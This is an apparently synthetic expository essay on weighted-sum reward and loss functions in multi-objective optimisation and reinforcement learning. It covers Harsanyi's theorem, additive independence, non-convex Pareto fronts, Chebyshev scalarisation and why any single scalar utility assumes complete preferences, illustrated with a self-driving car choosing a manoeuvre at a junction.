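# Weighted-sum reward functions and the assumption of complete preferences

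## What it means to reduce several objectives to one number

In scalarised optimisation, a designer measures every option on several objectives, such as safety and speed, combines the measurements into one number with a formula, and has a computer search for the option with the best number. The usual formula multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the products. Structural engineers use this method to trade the mass of a design against its stiffness, and machine-learning researchers use it to train one neural network on several tasks. Philosophers and economists are interested in it because anyone who uses a formula that ranks every pair of options seems to assume that every pair has a ranking.

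Self-driving cars are a standard example. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a vehicle's planning module picks a trajectory at every time step by minimising a single cost function, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. In a simplified version with two objectives, suppose the planner at a busy junction scores three manoeuvres on safety and progress, with higher scores better on both. Stopping and waiting (A) scores (10, 0), pulling out into a gap (B) scores (0, 10), and creeping forward (C) scores (4, 4).

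### The weighted sum

An objective is one quantity that the designer wants to be large or small, with a number for each option. Write f1(x) for the score of option x on the first objective, f2(x) for its score on the second, and so on. The weighted sum is then

U(x) = w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x) + ... + wn·fn(x)

and the list (w1, ..., wn) is the weight vector. Authors usually require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The second requirement costs nothing, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the options as it was. Scalarisation is the wider term, covering any rule that turns several scores into one number; scoring each option by its worst objective would also count.

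The total is called a reward if larger values are better, and a loss or cost if smaller values are better. Changing its sign converts one into the other. The term "reward" is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback.

| Manoeuvre | Safety | Progress | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | Total at (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
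| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights A and B tie. Shift the weights towards safety and A wins outright, with C second and B last.

All three manoeuvres are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A is the safest, B makes the most progress, and C makes more progress than A and is safer than B. The scores alone therefore give no reason to reject any of them. By contrast, C would beat a fourth manoeuvre at (3, 3) on both objectives, so anyone who cares about safety and progress could discard the fourth without asking how much each objective matters.

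### Why learning algorithms want one number

The simplest reason to reduce several objectives to one number is to sort the options. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a computer with one number per option can always find the highest-scoring option or a tie. Lists of numbers do not have this property. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A single reward puts all policies in a complete order by their expected totals. With a vector reward, one policy can be better on one objective and worse on another, and the algorithm cannot determine which is optimal without being told how to prioritise the objectives.

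Training a neural network gives a second reason to combine objectives into one number. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that methods that don't use gradients struggle on networks with millions or billions of parameters. But several losses have several gradients, and two of them may require moving the same parameter in opposite directions. A weighted sum resolves this conflict because it has a single gradient, which is the weighted sum of the separate gradients.

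Gradient descent needs a single direction at each step, because the parameters can only move one way at a time. This is a weaker requirement than a single exchange rate between objectives for the whole of training. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) describes a method that keeps the objectives' gradients separate as the rows of a matrix. At each step, the method projects the gradients to remove the conflict between them and combines them into one update.

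The third reason is specific to tasks that unfold over time. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The standard algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that this equation relies on rewards adding up over time. Weighted sums preserve this additivity. Suppose two steps have scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10), with no discounting. Weighting each score by one half and then adding the steps gives 5 + 5 = 10, and adding the steps first and then weighting (10, 10) also gives 10. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the step-by-step total is 0 + 0 = 0, while the product of the summed scores is 100. Many other formulas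 have the same problem, which partly explains why the weighted sum is so common.

### Weights as exchange rates

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Chen and colleagues use the natural but less exact description of a weight as the importance of its objective. Under the first definition, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one objective can be exchanged for the other without changing the total. At (0.7, 0.3), giving up 7 units of progress for 3 units of safety leaves the total unchanged, because 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 both equal 2.1. If one plots the options with an objective on each axis, those with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the relative weight, as Boyd and Lall show in *Multi-objective least-squares*, lecture slides for a Stanford course. Because the line is straight, the rate is the same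 for a car that is already very safe and for one that is barely safe.

A weighted sum is well suited to goods sold on an open market, where the weights are market prices and the total is the sum of each price times its quantity. Safety and progress have no such market, so somebody has to make up their weights.

The right weight for an objective also depends on the unit it is measured in. Suppose the progress score counts metres gained, and a programmer switches it to centimetres. A stays at (10, 0), B becomes (0, 1000) and C becomes (4, 400). With weights (0.7, 0.3), the totals are now 7, 300 and 122.8, so A drops from first place to last even though nobody's priorities have changed. Dividing the progress weight by 100, to 0.003, restores the old totals of 7, 3 and 4. The claim that two objectives "count equally" is therefore meaningful only if their units are specified.

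TU Delft's course page *Multi-objective optimization using scipy* warns that preset weights generally need objectives in comparable units, and the abstract of *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* (2005) recommends transforming objectives to similar units and orders of magnitude. Rescaling stops the original choice of units from affecting the result, but the weighted sum still sets an exchange rate between objectives. One common recipe divides each score by the range of scores among the available options. In the toy case both ranges are 10, and equal weights still leave A and B tied. Adding a fourth manoeuvre at (−90, 0) changes the planner's choice, even though nobody would take that option. The safety range grows to 100, each unit of safety counts for a tenth as much as before, and B easily beats A.

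The same difficulty arises less visibly in training neural networks, where one loss may be in the hundreds and another in the hundredths. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) notes that manually chosen weights depend on the problem and are sensitive to these magnitudes.

A weight also does not determine an objective's share of the outcome. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power system whose designers want twice the average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. In the junction example, raising the safety weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the planner's choice from B to A, but raising it further, up to 1, does not change the choice again. No weights make the planner pick C.

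### Fixing the weights or sweeping over them

One use of a weight vector is to fix the trade-off before the optimiser runs, so that the computer returns one answer. In practice the weights are often a guess that the designer revises. Hayes and colleagues describe how this works for a water reservoir. The designer puts a large penalty on floods, a reward on power output and a smaller penalty on unmet demand for irrigation, trains the system, looks at what it does, and adjusts the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process", and they object that it leaves engineers deciding matters that belong to, say, a government. Marler and Arora had earlier complained, in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, that despite the many published applications there was little comprehensive discussion of what the weights signify.

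The other use is a sweep, in which the designer solves the problem under many weight vectors and hands over the winning options as a menu. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state the result that makes this worthwhile: if every weight is positive, the winning option is Pareto-optimal. Any option that was at least as good on every objective and better on one would have had a better total. In a sweep, the weights are a search tool, and no single weight vector expresses anybody's view of the right trade-off.

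Sweeping over weights can waste computation because many weight vectors return the same option (a hundred of them at the junction would return A and B over and over). *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) studies how to sample weights without that redundancy. With a large neural network, every new vector can require another training run. Celik and colleagues try to avoid this by feeding the weights into the network as an input. For each batch of training data, their method draws a random weight vector, combines the losses with it and updates the network once, so that a user can specify the trade-off after training.

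Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for a menu of plans. In the first, the weights become known too late to compute a plan from them. For example, a transport authority may want to balance commuters' time against the cost of pollution credits, whose market price changes daily. If it has no time to compute a new plan each morning, it can prepare a plan for every price in advance and look up the right one. In the second, nobody can state the weights. A new train line would speed up the network but spoil a beautiful view, and the planners cannot say how many minutes the view is worth. They may still find it easier to choose between finished plans than to answer hypothetical questions about the tradeoff.

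Roijers and colleagues assume that a person choosing between plans collapses each plan's scores into a single utility, even if this happens implicitly and only in the person's head. This is a substantive assumption about people, and stating it properly requires some terms from decision theory.

### Preference, indifference and incomparability

A preference relation is the relation "at least as good as" between options, as some person or group judges them. Someone strictly prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them and considers them equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, x and y are incomparable, or, as many authors say, incommensurable.

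Completeness is the condition that, for any two options x and y, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, or both. Transitivity is the separate condition that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases a person may favour neither option. A slight improvement to one option can tell them apart. Wang mentions choosing a holiday as a hard choice with little at stake. Suppose Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture, Lisbon is cheaper, and a traveller prefers neither to the other. If Lisbon then becomes twenty euros cheaper, the traveller certainly prefers it to Lisbon at the old price. Had the two cities been exactly equal, transitivity would make the cheaper Lisbon better than Barcelona too. So if the traveller still has no preference between the cities, they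 were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. It assumes that the traveller is not merely short of information, and a minority of philosophers hold that such cases are always due to ignorance.

Wang stresses that incomparability is a relation between options, not between objectives. Safety and progress are different kinds of objective, but many choices between them are easy. Suppose the only options are A, which scores (10, 0), and a manoeuvre that scores (9.99, 10). Both are Pareto-optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other on both objectives, but almost anybody would choose the second. Pareto-optimality depends on the options' scores, while incomparability depends on the preferences of whoever is judging.

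With equal weights, manoeuvres A and B at the junction tie at 5. If A improves slightly, to (10.1, 0), its total rises to 5.05 and beats B's. The weighted sum therefore treats the two manoeuvres as equally good in the strict sense that any improvement to either one breaks the tie. A passenger might feel about the manoeuvres as the traveller felt about the two cities.

Wang concludes that a global reward or loss function presupposes completeness. Much of reinforcement learning has taken a more relaxed view, stated most directly in Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists among the common challenges to it the suspicion that one scalar cannot capture everything meant by "purpose". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Sutton and three co-authors,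 quotes their remark that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and answers that a scalar is only a special case, a reward vector with one entry. The underlying question is whether a designer who writes down a single reward assumes that the people the system serves really do rank every pair of options or judge them equal, or only that the system will act as though they did.

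## When a weighted sum is the right formula and which options it cannot select

A weighted sum is easy to compute, but that doesn't mean it ranks the options correctly. The best argument that it does comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that no other formula satisfies a few mild-looking conditions on preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The conditions concern lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes and known probabilities. A ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.

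Harsanyi was thinking of a society and its members, but the theorem applies equally to a car with several objectives. Suppose the ranking by safety alone obeys expected utility, the ranking by progress alone does too, and so does the overall ranking. One further condition, Pareto indifference, links them: if two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. Then the overall utility of any lottery p is

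V(p) = c + w1·V1(p) + ... + wn·Vn(p)

where V1 to Vn are the utilities for the separate objectives and c is a constant that has no effect on the ranking. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning and points out that the same weights must hold in every situation and for every policy.

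Pareto indifference makes the overall utility depend only on the list of separate utilities. In the junction example, suppose the scores are utilities, so that A has (10, 0) and B has (0, 10). Suppose also that A is worth 7 overall and B is worth 3. A fair coin toss between them has average utilities of (5, 5). Since the overall ranking also obeys expected utility, the toss is worth 5 overall, and by Pareto indifference so is every other option with utilities (5, 5). The same reasoning works for any probabilities and any pair of options, so averaging the separate utilities always averages the overall values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has that property.

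Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that the weights are non-negative if one replaces Pareto indifference with the stronger condition that an option at least as good on every objective is at least as good overall. Pitis keeps the weaker condition to allow for a sociopath whose preference for an option should count against it.

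The theorem assumes completeness because it requires the rankings to obey expected utility. Pitis states the axioms in terms of strict preference, and one of them, negative transitivity, requires that if x is not preferred to y, and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z. The traveller who has no preference between Barcelona and Lisbon, even after Lisbon becomes twenty euros cheaper, but prefers cheap Lisbon to Lisbon at the old price, violates this axiom. Cheap Lisbon is not preferred to Barcelona, and Barcelona is not preferred to Lisbon at the old price, so the axiom implies that cheap Lisbon is not preferred to Lisbon at the old price. Negative transitivity thus excludes incomparable options, and Pitis notes that, together with asymmetry (nobody prefers x to y and also y to x), it is equivalent to completeness and transitivity of "at least as good as".

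For a single objective with a numerical score, the assumption of completeness is a weak one, at least among options whose outcomes are certain. But whether the overall ranking is complete is the point in dispute. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that it is, so the theorem cannot be used to show this. Danan and colleagues prove a version without completeness, in which a set of weighted sums replaces the single one.

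A second premise is that everyone uses the same probabilities. Danan and colleagues list results showing that if each member of the society judges lotteries by his or her own beliefs, this kind of aggregation is impossible unless those beliefs agree. One engineer balancing safety against progress can use the same probabilities for both, but aggregation is harder when passengers and pedestrians disagree about how likely a collision is. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with the system's own probabilities, which is reasonable if the system is better informed than they are, but it ignores what they believe.

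### Objectives that interact

Pareto indifference seems harmless when the objectives are the interests of different people, but it is much less plausible when they are features of one option, because two features can be worth more or less together than apart.

Suppose a pilot approaching an airfield cares about two things, visibility and remaining fuel. In the first gamble, a coin toss gives her either good visibility and plenty of fuel, or poor visibility and almost no fuel. In the second, it gives her either good visibility and almost no fuel, or poor visibility and plenty of fuel. Any sensible pilot would take the second gamble, because she could either land at once in good visibility or use her plentiful fuel to circle or divert, while the first gamble could leave her with poor visibility and almost no fuel. Yet by Pareto indifference the two gambles should be equally good overall, because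 both give an even chance of good visibility and an even chance of plenty of fuel, which makes them equally good on each objective taken separately.

Her preferences violate a condition that the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call additive independence. Two objectives are additively independent if preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each objective's levels, not on which levels occur together. A weighted sum is the right formula only if this condition holds.

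A weaker condition gives a formula that can represent the pilot. In a survey of the field, Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines one objective as utility independent of another if preferences between gambles on the first, with the second held fixed, are the same wherever the second is fixed. When this holds in both directions, the overall utility has the form

u = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2

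where u1 and u2 run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The constant k1 is the utility of having the best level of the first objective and the worst of the second, and k2 is the reverse. If k1 and k2 add up to 1, the product term vanishes and a weighted sum remains. Suppose the pilot puts good visibility alone at 0.8 and plenty of fuel alone at 0.7. The constants add up to 1.5, so the product term has a coefficient of −0.5. Her first gamble is then worth 0.5 (the average of 1 and 0) and her second 0.75. Any weighted sum on the same scale would give both gambles 0.5.

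If the constants add up to more than 1, each objective can partly substitute for the other. If they add up to less than 1, the objectives complement each other. Ventilators and the nurses trained to run them are complements because a hospital with only one of the two can treat almost nobody.

Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and fuel left at touchdown (15 to 250 gallons). Yntema and Klem fitted a formula with product terms, which is more general than a weighted sum and needed eight scaling constants for the three objectives. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared the pilot's choices with the formula's predictions, and judged the results satisfactory. Keeney gives no comparison with simple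 addition, so we cannot tell from his account how much accuracy the extra constants added.

Whether two objectives are additively independent thus depends on the preferences of the person concerned, and an analyst can ask about them. For his doctoral thesis, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had to balance running short against letting blood expire. He checked utility independence with her before choosing a formula. The usual textbook test of additivity uses lotteries like the pilot's, but *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that, once the multiplicative form is established, two trade-off judgements are enough for any number of objectives. Keeney also allows that either formula may be a good approximation when its assumptions fail slightly. Another option is to choose different objectives.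 An airline that scores landings by the probability of an accident no longer has to add visibility to fuel, though it needs a model of how the two jointly cause accidents.

### The shape of the attainable set

Even when objectives are additively independent, a weighted sum can select only certain options. The highest-scoring option is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if every weight is positive. If all the weight is on safety, A ties with a manoeuvre at (10, −5), which is just as safe but makes less progress.

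The converse, that every Pareto-optimal option wins under some weights, requires a condition on the attainable set, which is the set of score lists that the available options produce. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. De Weer and colleagues state the theorem for objectives to be minimised, but it can be restated for scores to be maximised. Enlarge the attainable set by adding every point that some attainable point matches or beats on every score. If the enlarged set is convex, each Pareto-optimal option has the highest weighted total for some list of non-negative weights.

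With two objectives, options with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and raising the total moves that line outwards. The weighted sum selects the last attainable point the line touches. If the boundary bulges outwards everywhere, changing the weights tilts the line so that it can touch any boundary point last. The theorem guarantees only non-negative weights because some points require a weight of zero. For example, the topmost point of a circular disc is Pareto-optimal, but only a horizontal line touches it last, so the horizontal objective must have zero weight.

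If the boundary has a dent, the line touches the points on either side and never reaches the bottom of the dent. C is in such a dent, so no choice of weights selects it, even though it is Pareto-optimal. To prove this, let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on progress. A's total is 10w and B's is 10(1 − w). These add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. C's total is 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 for every w, so it always loses to A or B.

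If C's scores were raised, the range of weights that select it would widen gradually. At (5, 5), C would tie with A and B at equal weights and lose at all others. At (5.1, 5.1) it would win for safety weights between 0.49 and 0.51, and at (6, 6) for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A sweep over weights can therefore very easily miss an option that some weights would select.

A set that is not convex does not always contain unreachable options. If A and B were the only manoeuvres, the attainable set would be two separate points, which is not convex, yet each would win under some weights. The exact criterion uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the points. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) states it for robot paths: a weighted sum can recover only the Pareto-optimal solutions that lie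 on the hull.

If the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, it is correct to rule out C. A coin toss between A and B has average utilities of (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. Under expected utility, a coin toss cannot be better than both of its possible outcomes, so at least one of A and B must be better than C. Anyone who still wants the car to creep forward must reject one of the premises or deny that the scores are utilities.

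The second course is usually the sensible one. Engineers tend to score options in physical units, but the fourth metre of clearance from a lorry matters more than the tenth. Suppose the utility of each score is the square root of one tenth of the score. A then has utilities (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has about (0.63, 0.63). With equal weights, A and B total 0.5 and C totals 0.63, so the weighted sum now selects C. No weights could select C using the raw scores, but changing the scale makes it possible because the dent in the boundary depended on the scale as well as on the manoeuvres. This requires finding out how utility depends on the score, which is more work than choosing two weights.

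Dents are common in engineering. De Weer and colleagues studied the layout of material in a structure, computing trade-offs between pairs of objectives such as volume, flexibility under load and maximum stress. Such problems have many local optima, designs that no small change improves. Each family of local optima traces its own trade-off curve, and the Pareto front (the curve of all Pareto-optimal results) consists of segments from different curves. It can bend inwards or break, whereas earlier papers had often reported smooth, convex fronts. Weighted sums produced clusters of designs in some regions and gaps in others.

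### Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced options

Although convexity guarantees that suitable weights exist, a designer who tries a regular grid of weights may not see a representative range of options. Das and Dennis (1997) explain why in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. The weights determine the slope of the line, and the winner is the point where the boundary has that slope. Equal steps in the weights can therefore move the winner by very different distances, depending on how sharply the boundary curves. A small change in slope moves the winner a long way where the boundary is nearly straight, while even a large change barely moves it around a sharp bend.

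Suppose the junction offered a continuous range of manoeuvres in which a safety score of s, from 0 to 10, goes with a progress score of 10 − s²/10. This boundary bulges outwards, so every point on it is selected by some weight. A safety weight of w selects s = 5w/(1 − w), capped at 10.

| Safety weight | Safety of the winner | Progress of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
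| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 and above | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The first step in the table adds about 0.7 to safety, while raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2.5. All weights from two thirds upwards return the same manoeuvre, so a third of the grid is wasted. Getting safety scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 requires weights of about 0.29, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.62, which nobody could guess without knowing the curve.

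Das and Dennis later proposed a method called normal boundary intersection. It spaces points evenly along the line joining the best options for the separate objectives, then searches outwards from each point at a right angle to the line until it reaches the boundary. According to MIT lecture slides by de Weck and Willcox, the points it finds are remarkably evenly spaced, but if the boundary is dented enough, some of them are not Pareto-optimal and have to be filtered out.

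### Scoring by the worst shortfall

Other formulas can select C without any change of scale. One of the simplest sets a minimum for one objective and maximises the other. If the car must score at least 4 on safety, A and C qualify, and the formula selects C because it makes more progress. De Weer and colleagues note that suitable limits can recover every Pareto-optimal option, but that a badly chosen limit may rule out every option, as a safety minimum of 11 would here.

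Chebyshev scalarisation treats the objectives more symmetrically. It starts from the ideal point, which combines the best attainable score on each objective and is usually not attainable itself. For each option it calculates the shortfall from the ideal on every objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest. The option with the smallest result wins. At the junction the ideal point is (10, 10), and with weights of 0.5 the arithmetic is:

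| Manoeuvre | Scores | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| B | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| C | (4, 4) | (6, 6) | (3, 3) | 3 |

C wins for any safety weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Razzaq and colleagues confirm that a weighted maximum can in principle reach any Pareto-optimal point, but they add that the weights are hard to interpret. A weight in a weighted sum at least gives an exchange rate between safety and progress. Under Chebyshev scalarisation, only the objective with the worst weighted shortfall affects the score, so a gain in safety counts only when safety is that objective.

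The formula also counts only the worst shortfall, so it can give a clear improvement no better score. For example, a manoeuvre at (4, 5) improves on C but would tie with it at equal weights. The ideal point also depends on which options are available. If we add a manoeuvre at (30, −100), which nobody would choose, the ideal moves to (30, 10). At equal weights A now scores 10, C 13 and B 15, so the winner changes from C to A.

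Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the ties with a smooth version of the formula, in which every shortfall counts and the largest counts most. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each list of positive weights then has exactly one best list of expected scores, that the best list changes continuously with the weights, and that every Pareto-optimal list is best for some weights. The ideal point remains a difficulty, because a system that learns from experience has to estimate the best attainable scores.

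### Randomising between options

Some defenders of the weighted sum reply that options like C are not worth selecting. If the car chooses between A and B by coin toss at every junction, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Allowing every possible mixture fills in the straight line between A and B, so the set of attainable averages is convex and C is no longer Pareto-optimal.

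In reinforcement learning, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of scores ordinary policies can attain is convex, and that every Pareto-optimal list of scores is optimal for some non-negative weights, not all zero. This contradicts a belief they trace back more than a decade, that the set has an irregular shape and weighted sums must therefore miss some of the good policies.

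The result depends on the problem having finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and no end, and on all objectives sharing a single discount factor (the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay). The scores must be expected discounted totals, and the policies must be allowed to choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This restriction to the current state makes the result less obvious than in the coin-toss case, because such a policy cannot toss a coin at the start and remember the outcome. The result still holds because a policy's expected total depends only on how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are exactly the average of theirs, so its scores are also the average of theirs.

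Lu and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are not the limiting factor, but their own analysis shows that this helps little in practice. With a safety weight above 0.5 the best mixture of A and B is pure A, and below 0.5 it is pure B. At exactly 0.5, A, B and all their mixtures tie, so the formula gives no reason to choose an even mixture over either extreme. In general, almost every list of weights selects a corner of the attainable set, where a deterministic policy is optimal. The mixtures in between are optimal only for exact weights that nobody knows in advance, and even then they tie with each other. To break the ties, Lu and colleagues add a term to the reward that favours spreading probability over several actions. Kubo and colleagues object that a strong term of this kind pulls the policy away from the original objectives.

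A car that decides by coin toss never creeps forward. On each trip it either waits indefinitely or pulls out into the gap, so a passenger who wanted a balance between safety and progress never gets one. The average over many trips is arguably the right measure for a company that cares about its fleet's yearly totals, but it is the wrong one for the passenger, and the convexity theorem doesn't cover single trips. The theorem also doesn't help where regulators or engineers insist on a predictable policy, because the attainable set then shrinks to separate points again.

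Chebyshev scalarisation can rank the coin toss above or below C, depending on when one takes the average. If one averages the scores first, the toss scores (5, 5) and its weighted shortfall is 2.5 on each objective, so it beats C. If one applies the formula to each outcome and then averages, the toss gets 5 whichever way the coin lands, so C wins. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way. Averaging first ranks the toss above both A and B, which expected utility does not allow. Averaging last obeys expected utility but violates Pareto indifference, because it distinguishes between lotteries with the same average on every objective. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any formula other than a weighted sum must violate one of his conditions.

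### Objectives with different discount factors

Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions faces a difficulty with discounting future rewards. Lu and colleagues assume one discount factor for every objective. Pitis asks what happens when the discount factors differ, as they might for a household robot serving a patient person and an impatient one.

In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow counts half as much as play today. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem permits. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But the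 agent faces the same choice tomorrow, so it plays again. It does this every day and ends up with 1.00, the lowest of the four totals.

The cause is a shift in the relative weights. Seen from today, tomorrow's play has a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, so the ratio of work's weight to play's is 1.8 times what it is today. The ratio grows by the same factor at every further step, and after five steps it is almost nineteen times today's. When tomorrow comes, the agent goes back to equal weights and abandons the plan. No ordinary discounted reward can reproduce the original plan, because a single discount factor would have to equal 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Pitis proves more generally that if discount factors may differ, no overall ranking can satisfy expected utility, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency (today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with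 tomorrow's) in all cases.

He fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After one step of play, the agent gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. Tracking the weights requires storing only one extra number per objective. However, the reward now depends on more than the current state and action, which departs from the standard form of reinforcement learning and from the usual reading of Sutton's reward hypothesis.

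Pitis acknowledges that the repair has a drawback. An agent with perfectly consistent plans follows its initial preferences forever, so if each step represents a new generation, the first generation's preferences control what happens in all later ones. He proposes a compromise that gives up some consistency by letting old preferences gradually lose influence.

History-dependent weights and Chebyshev scalarisation both avoid some limits of the fixed weighted sum, but both still rank every pair of options. At the junction, Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights gives A and B the same worst weighted shortfall, 5. If A's progress rises from 0 to 0.1, its worst weighted shortfall falls to 4.95 and it ranks ahead of B. A passenger who has no preference between A and B before or after this change disagrees with this formula as much as with the weighted sum.

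## Why a single scalar function requires complete preferences

A function U represents a person's preferences if, for every pair of options x and y, x is at least as good as y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adopts this standard definition for reinforcement learning. The definition contains two conditions. The first is that if x is at least as good as y, then U(x) ≥ U(y). The second is that if U(x) ≥ U(y), then x is at least as good as y. The second condition alone implies that the preferences are complete.

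### The proof

Suppose that U represents a person's preferences.

1. Take any two options, x and y. U gives each of them a real number.
2. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Hence U(x) ≥ U(y), or U(y) ≥ U(x), or both.
3. If U(x) ≥ U(y), then x is at least as good as y. If U(y) ≥ U(x), then y is at least as good as x. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
4. Since x and y could be any options, the person ranks every pair or judges it equally good, which is completeness.

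No step of the proof uses weights or addition, so it also holds for Chebyshev scalarisation, a product of scores, or a neural network that outputs a single rating. Changing the formula therefore cannot allow incomparable options. Replacing the single number with a list of numbers does allow them, because the second step is false for lists. For example, neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is at least as large as the other in both positions.

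### What the small-improvement test adds

Suppose a passenger has no preference between manoeuvre A, which scores (10, 0), and manoeuvre B, which scores (0, 10). Let A+ be a slightly safer version of A that scores (10.5, 0). She prefers A+ to A but still has no preference between A+ and B.

No scalar function U can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. She would prefer whichever of A and B had the higher value, so U(A) must equal U(B). By the same reasoning, U(A+) must equal U(B). Then U(A+) equals U(A), which is impossible because she prefers A+ to A.

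With equal weights, A+ totals 5.25 and beats B. Adjusting the weights only moves the problem to another pair. Lowering the safety weight to about 0.488 makes A+ tie with B, but B then beats A by 5.12 to 4.88.

A defender of completeness could reject transitivity instead. Perhaps the passenger is indifferent between A and B, and also between B and A+, because she notices half a unit of safety only when she compares two nearly identical manoeuvres. The psychologist Duncan Luce described such preferences in 1956, in a model where people notice only differences above a threshold. Her preferences would then be complete but not transitive. No function could represent them, because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. The small-improvement test therefore shows that completeness or transitivity fails, and it is evidence against completeness only if we assume transitivity.

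### Complete preferences that no function represents

A single scalar function requires complete preferences, but not all complete preferences can be represented by one. The standard counterexample, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic preference, which orders options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose a designer always prefers the safer of two manoeuvres, however small the difference, and considers progress only when they are equally safe. These preferences are complete because any two manoeuvres can be compared by safety and then, if equally safe, by progress, with a tie only if both scores match.

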